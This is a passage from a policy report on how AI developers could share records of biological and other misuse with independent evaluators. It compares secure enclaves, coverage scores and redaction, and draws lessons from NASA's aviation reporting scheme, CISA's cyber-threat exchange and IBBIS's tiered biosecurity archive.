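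Enclaves also take a lot of organising. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, because the hardware slows computation by less than 5 per cent. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties have to be online at the same time. Some of this effort could be shared. NIST, the American standards agency, has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on evaluations that use real-world or sensitive data, which is closer to what misuse records would require.

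### Scoring a test against the records

The developer could also compare an evaluator's test with its own misuse data and give the evaluator a single coverage score. Investigators would list the tasks in each recorded case, check whether the test includes a task that calls for similar work, and report the share of recorded tasks with a match.

Suppose a developer's cases contain 40 tasks and a test covers 26 of them, a score of 65 per cent. The score shows that the test has gaps, but a breakdown would be much more useful because it would also show where they are.

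| Type of task | In the records | Covered by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 20 | 18 |
| Planning and analysis | 10 | 6 |
| Writing software | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 26 |

The evaluator now knows to add software tasks without having seen any of the cases. But the score depends on what counts as a match. A strict judge might accept only 15 of the 26, which would lower the score to 38 per cent. The two sides should agree beforehand on examples of good and bad matches.

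If the developer's staff make the comparison, they see the test, and it could end up in the model's training data. An enclave would avoid this. Trask and colleagues give the classic example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Both can send their bank balances to an enclave that outputs only the answer. A coverage score would need a program that can detect whether two pieces of text describe similar work. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a prototype in which language models process private text from different parties inside an enclave, while a separate model supervises them. Its experiments used public questions and documents, so they don't show how well such a program would match ambiguous laboratory requests.

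An evaluator could misuse the score to search the records. If adding one task to the test raises the number of matches from 26 to 27, the evaluator learns that some user asked for that kind of help. The developer can prevent this by limiting how often an evaluator may request a score and requiring several changes to the test each time.

| Method | What stays private | What the evaluator can't learn | Closest trial |
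|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Names and dangerous details | Whether the model's help was correct | Anthropic's published cases, which are summaries |
| Rewriting by experts | The original text | How the user phrased the request | Examples written for Anthropic from users' topics |
| Synthetic prompts | All conversations | Anything the description leaves out | The nuclear classifier |
| Automated clustering | Individual conversations, unless an attack succeeds | Rare behaviour | Three outside studies of Claude users |
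| Noisy counts | Whether any one person is in the data | Small numbers | Google's study of image requests |
| Secure enclave | The records and the evaluator's program | Anything the program doesn't look for | Tests of a Google model |
| Coverage score | The records and, in an enclave, the test | Which cases the test misses | A prototype that used public text |

Clustering and noisy counts work poorly for the most serious biological cases because there are so few. Rewriting suits those cases better, since an expert can learn a lot from one conversation and a developer with a dozen cases could have them all rewritten. Clustering is more useful for learning what harmless biologists ask, which an evaluator needs to know to measure false alarms.

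### Could the developer's choices mislead the evaluator?

In every method the developer decides which records to include, and even an honest decision can distort the results. Suppose a developer's classifier stopped 60 of 100 cases and missed 40. The developer withholds 30 of the missed cases because they show how users got round the safeguards, much as Anthropic withheld some categories in its pilot. The classifier missed only 10 of the remaining 70 cases, so the evaluator would conclude that it misses 14 per cent of such cases, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

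The developer can withhold the 30 cases and still correct this by telling the evaluator how many there are and how the classifier handled them. It should also write down its rule for choosing cases before it looks at the results. Otherwise it could choose cases that make its safeguards look good or, if it wants stricter regulation, that make the threat look serious.

Rewriting can introduce a different error, because experts tend to write clearly and a classifier may recognise a clear request more easily than the muddled original. A developer can measure this by running both versions through the same classifier. The results for an invented set of 200 requests might look like this.

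| | Rewritten version blocked | Rewritten version allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original blocked | 115 | 5 | 120 |
| Original allowed | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The classifier blocks 60 per cent of the original requests and 85 per cent of the rewritten ones. It blocks the rewritten versions of 55 of the 80 originals that got through, so a test built from the rewritten requests would miss more than two-thirds of the classifier's failures. The developer could give the evaluator this table without revealing any of the requests. If the gap is large, the experts can rewrite the requests again and keep more of the original wording.

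The nuclear project suggests that such gaps exist. The classifier raised no false alarms on synthetic prompts but raised some on real conversations. News stories, which the prompt writers had not thought to include, caused these false alarms.

These checks depend on figures from the developer, who could leave out cases. To test for this, an evaluator could get permission from the developer's management to make 20 realistic misuse attempts from ordinary accounts, without telling the developer's investigators which accounts it used. Later it would ask how many of the 20 appeared in the records. If only 12 did, the evaluator would know that the records were incomplete, either because the developer failed to detect the other eight or because it left them out.

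## Who should hold the data and decide who sees it?

All of these methods leave the records with the developer, and an evaluator who suspects that some are missing can do little except run checks like the one with 20 test accounts. The developer could instead give copies to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, to a government institute, or to a trusted intermediary. A trusted intermediary is an independent body that holds sensitive data from several sources and controls who may use it. Nobody has publicly announced one for AI misuse data, but schemes in aviation, cybersecurity and DNA synthesis give some idea of how it might work.

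### How aviation separates reports from punishment

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline warned only its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). AI companies risk a similar failure if one of them discovers a new kind of misuse and tells only its own staff.

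The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a voluntary reporting scheme and asked NASA to run it because NASA has no role in enforcing aviation rules. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and NASA promises not to give the FAA anything that would identify the people involved.

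According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the sender with questions. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the sender's name, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. The FAA wrote in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

Pilots also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

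NASA has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976 and now usually gets more than 10,000 a month. It has issued about 8,150 safety alerts, or one for every 280 reports. The reports also contributed to changes in cockpit rules and training, although NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents they prevented.

A pilot who files one of these reports describes his or her own mistake and wants to stay anonymous, whereas a developer sharing misuse data would be reporting a user who never agreed to take part and may be an adversary. Limited immunity could still encourage developers to admit their own mistakes. For example, a company could avoid a fine by promptly reporting an accidental filter failure, but not if it had knowingly left the filter off.

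The aviation scheme's promise of anonymity does not cover crimes, and NASA sends reports of them to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names left in. A misuse scheme would need a similar exception, but that exception could apply to much of the collection because so many of the records concern people under suspicion. The holder would need a high threshold for passing on names, or it would become a channel for reporting scientists to the police.

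The small number of misuse cases is another problem. NASA can destroy an original report because someone else will probably report the same hazard, but an evaluator with a dozen biological cases may need the originals to check the developer's judgment. NASA also puts many of its reports in a public database, which would be reckless for cases that adversaries could learn from. Even NASA's huge collection is not a statistically valid sample, according to the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, because people choose what to report.

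### What happened to automated cyber-threat sharing

Cybersecurity is closer to AI misuse because it involves adversaries. Companies in many industries exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which the companies often control themselves. Eight American telecoms firms founded one in 2026 and formed its first board from their own heads of security, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026).

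The US government also runs a more open exchange. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created it in 2016 so that computers could send each other technical signs of an attack in real time. Participation is free and voluntary. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has audited the exchange several times, most recently in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

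| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 304 | 135 | 105 |
| Threat indicators and defensive measures shared | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 10.3 million |

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the 2022 collapse happened largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns. The 2024 recovery also depended on one participant, a cybersecurity company that supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. The auditors criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit others. DHS OIG (2022) had already found that the exchange had made limited progress in improving the quality of its information.

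The participants interviewed for the 2025 audit found the exchange useful. But only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave feedback, and none was a federal agency, so satisfied users may be over-represented.

A collection of AI misuse cases could come to depend heavily on one contributor. If Anthropic supplied 90% of the cases, evaluators would mostly learn about people who try to misuse Claude, and they would lose almost all the data if the company withdrew. Whoever holds the collection should therefore tell evaluators how many cases came from each company.

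The automation itself would be of little use for biology. A computer can block a hacker's internet address without information about who used it or why, but a person has to read a biological case and judge what it means. The exchange also handles millions of items, so it can still work when many of them are poor, whereas a single misleading case could distort a test built from five cases.

### The proposed American AI centre

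In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. IT-ISAC, an existing centre for technology companies, responded with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which favours using the existing centres instead. IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a competitor, but the government was also worried about duplication.

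In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). By November, there was still no public sign of a launch. The White House had a new AI task force by then, and Geller reported that public discussions of the task force had left out CISA (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

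In July 2026 the government launched a different body, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which federal agencies, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the repair of software flaws. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes participation as voluntary and lists the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as managers.

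Neither the proposed ISAC nor Gold Eagle would give biological evaluators the data they need, such as records of requests for help with virology. The ISAC is for AI-related cybersecurity threats, and Gold Eagle is for helping to repair software flaws. The government could widen either body's remit, but it would also have to find staff who understand biology.

Companies may also be reluctant to join while their legal protection is uncertain. Congress has extended the 2015 cyber-sharing law to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Why Trusted Data-Sharing Is Top of Mind for FedCiv Leaders* (2026) reported in October that Senator Rand Paul was blocking a longer renewal. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out that the Department of Homeland Security has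 replaced an advisory council on critical infrastructure without keeping the old council's liability protections. On 12 November, the White House task force discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, but it announced no rule or new protection.

### A restricted archive for dangerous protein designs

A study led by Microsoft, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), offers a closer model for sharing a small amount of dangerous data. Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for sequences that could produce something harmful. The researchers tested whether this software could recognise toxins that AI had redesigned, and thousands of the altered versions got through. They then worked with screening providers to improve the software, and published in October 2025,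 almost two years after Microsoft's first technical report on the problem.

Other scientists needed the data to check the work, but publishing all of it could have helped someone evade screening. The team therefore placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Under the arrangement, material can be released if it becomes less dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS can't continue.

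The same system could work for redacted misuse cases. A test designer might get access to actor profiles after a basic check, but have to explain a specific project to see the order of requests in a serious case. NTI has proposed a similar principle for biological AI tools, where access depends on how risky the tool is (*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, 2026).

IBBIS has an easier job than a holder of misuse data would. Microsoft's team created the protein designs, so the archive contains no customer conversations or evidence from a live investigation. It also holds the results of one finished study, whereas an intermediary for misuse data would need new cases from companies that might prefer to withhold embarrassing ones. One of IBBIS's staff, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the study, so IBBIS wasn't a complete outsider. An intermediary that helped investigate misuse cases would likewise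 be less suited to judging the investigations.

The DNA example also shows that sharing a solution doesn't make everyone use it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) acknowledged that most screening was still voluntary and that standards varied between providers. Evaluators could build better tests from misuse data, but some developers might never run them.

### Comparing the four holders

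| | Developer | Industry body | Government institute | Independent intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from developers | None | Low if members control it | High, though politicians may interfere | High if developers can't control its budget |
| Security | No extra copy to protect | An extra copy, and leaks to rivals are possible | Cleared staff and secure buildings | Has to build its own protection |
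| Legal standing | Already holds the data | Needs contracts and care with competition law | Can hold classified data, but American agencies face strict privacy limits | Needs contracts, with no special legal powers |
| Companies covered | One | Six in the Frontier Model Forum | Those that agree or that a law compels | Those that agree |
| Speed | Immediate | Potentially fast between members | Fast in an emergency, slow if evaluators need clearances | Probably days or weeks |
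| Evaluators abroad | The company decides | None in the Forum's current agreement | The government may restrict access | Possible within privacy and export law |

Leaving all the data with the developer minimizes the risk of leaks but makes the evaluation least independent. It also prevents anyone from piecing together a project that a user has split between companies, as happened in the chikungunya case.

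Matching records across companies is difficult if the holder deletes identities, as NASA does. Companies could instead use a shared secret method to replace each email address or payment detail with a code. Matching codes would show that two accounts shared a detail without revealing it to the intermediary. A careful user could escape this check by opening each account with different details, so investigators would still have to look for similarities in the work done on each account.

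Governments have the most experience of protecting secrets, and they are the only sensible holders of nuclear weapon designs. But American companies have recent reasons to be wary of their own government. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a dispute over a jailbreak. Anthropic restored access later that month after reaching an agreement. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that the two sides had to invent rules as they went along and that trust between them is now low. A company might hesitate to share data on its worst failures with a government that could use it to justify taking a product off the market.

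The aviation scheme avoided this problem by keeping the reports away from the regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute could offer something similar if the government promised not to use the institute's records for enforcement. The institute would also face fewer obstacles under the American Stored Communications Act than a US agency would. But it would still depend on the goodwill of American companies, and the US government has already asked two of them to delay the institute's access to models.

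An independent intermediary seems best placed to hold case reports, actor profiles and redacted conversations. It could combine several companies' records and let a committee decide who sees them, so that no developer could exclude a critic. Developers should be able to object to an applicant on security grounds, but the committee should make the decision and publish how many applications it refuses. Raw conversations should stay with the developer, where an evaluator could analyse them in an enclave. Urgent threats should go straight to the authorities, because a committee that meets once a month would be too slow to help stop an attack.

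An intermediary based outside the United States, such as IBBIS, would be less exposed to pressure from the US government, but American export law would still limit what American companies could send it. Evaluators in China would probably get little more than case counts, since governments would treat detailed cases as a security risk.

### Should membership stay narrow?

The Frontier Model Forum defends its narrow agreement by arguing that its members employ the people who build safeguards, so they can act on what they learn. A narrow scope also keeps out information that lacks context or clear relevance. The Forum adds that because sharing is voluntary, companies will share less if they fear that a recipient might sue them, fine them or help a competitor.

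The government's cyber exchange was open to anyone willing to sign its terms, but it did not attract a broad range of contributors, and one company ended up supplying most of the data. A few committed members might have shared better information than hundreds of passive ones. Each extra recipient also adds some risk of a leak.

But the argument for having few contributors doesn't justify having equally few readers. IBBIS holds material from a single project and can still consider outsiders' applications for access. The Forum warns that badly designed schemes can fail to get information to the "stakeholders who most need it". Independent test designers fit that description because they can't see any company's records, while the Forum's members can at least see their own.

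Hersman objects that government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about biological misuse, even though the relevant intelligence is highly classified and real cases are rare. She wants them to build trust and agree on procedures before the next crisis. She is mainly concerned with governments, but evaluators have a similar problem. If they first hear of a new kind of attacker during a crisis, they won't have time to recruit suitable volunteers and run a trial.

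The Forum told a workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, so it has the advantage that members can talk to it without talking to a regulator. But it is not separate from the companies, as NASA is from the airlines in aviation, and NASA attributes its steady supply of reports partly to being independent of both the airlines and the regulator. The Forum could keep its existing exchange for jailbreaks, which members need to fix quickly, and send selected cases to an intermediary that serves evaluators.

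### Vetting, staff time and delays

Evaluators can be vetted less strictly than they would be for a government security clearance. CISA had 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, including 396 granted that year, so clearing outsiders is possible on a fairly large scale. But American clearances normally go only to citizens. If an official added a classified detail to a company's case report, foreign evaluators could lose access to the whole report. The intermediary should keep classified intelligence in a separate file and use identity checks, references and contracts to control access to everything else.

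Some records would also need a secure reading room with no phones or internet access. Traveling there might cost a small evaluator in another country more than the vetting. Remote access to redacted cases would be cheaper, and the intermediary could reserve the reading room for the few files that might cause serious harm if someone photographed them.

The developer's staff would probably bear the heaviest burden. If a case contains 3,000 messages and two people each spend one minute per message removing names and dangerous details, the case takes 100 hours. A dozen such cases would take 1,200 hours, or about two-thirds of one person's working year. Hiring someone else for this work would be hard because it needs the same biologists and investigators who look for new misuse.

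An intermediary would reduce the paperwork. If six companies each made separate agreements with ten evaluators, they would need 60 agreements. With an intermediary, the companies and evaluators would need only 16. The companies could also prepare each case once instead of answering ten slightly different requests.

Vetting evaluators and preparing the data should not delay a model's release if both happen before evaluators receive the model. The intermediary could keep a list of approved evaluators and send them new cases twice a year, regardless of when companies plan to launch models. It might need to share a newly discovered jailbreak sooner, but evaluators can test old cases on a new model without requesting anything more.

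### Who pays the evaluators?

The government's cyber exchange costs about $1 million a month to run. Even if an intermediary for misuse data cost as much, six companies could fund it by paying $2 million a year each. It should cost considerably less, since it would handle dozens of cases instead of millions of indicators, although it would need good security and biologists, who are expensive to hire.

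The source of an evaluator's funding matters more than the amount. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its income may soften its criticism to win the next contract. If the developer also controls access to misuse data, it can punish a critic by withholding records as well as by ending the contract. The intermediary would prevent the developer from withholding records, but not from ending the contract.

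Developers could pay into a common fund according to their size, and the intermediary could choose and pay the evaluators. The FAA pays NASA to run the aviation scheme but can't obtain confidential reports, which shows that a funder can accept limits on what it sees. Funding can still be insecure. Wiles reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that some pilots worried in 2025 about cuts to the scheme, though their association had been told that the government was only conducting a routine review. Companies that funded an intermediary year by year could threaten it with cuts after an unwelcome report, so they should commit money for several years at a time.

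A common fund wouldn't stop an evaluator from selling other services to the companies. The intermediary could require evaluators to disclose that income, and could assign each company's cases to evaluators who don't depend on that company for money. Finding such evaluators would be much harder for biological tests than for general software audits, because few organisations have the necessary expertise and several already work for the leading developers. Governments or charities might have to pay for some evaluators who take no money from AI companies.
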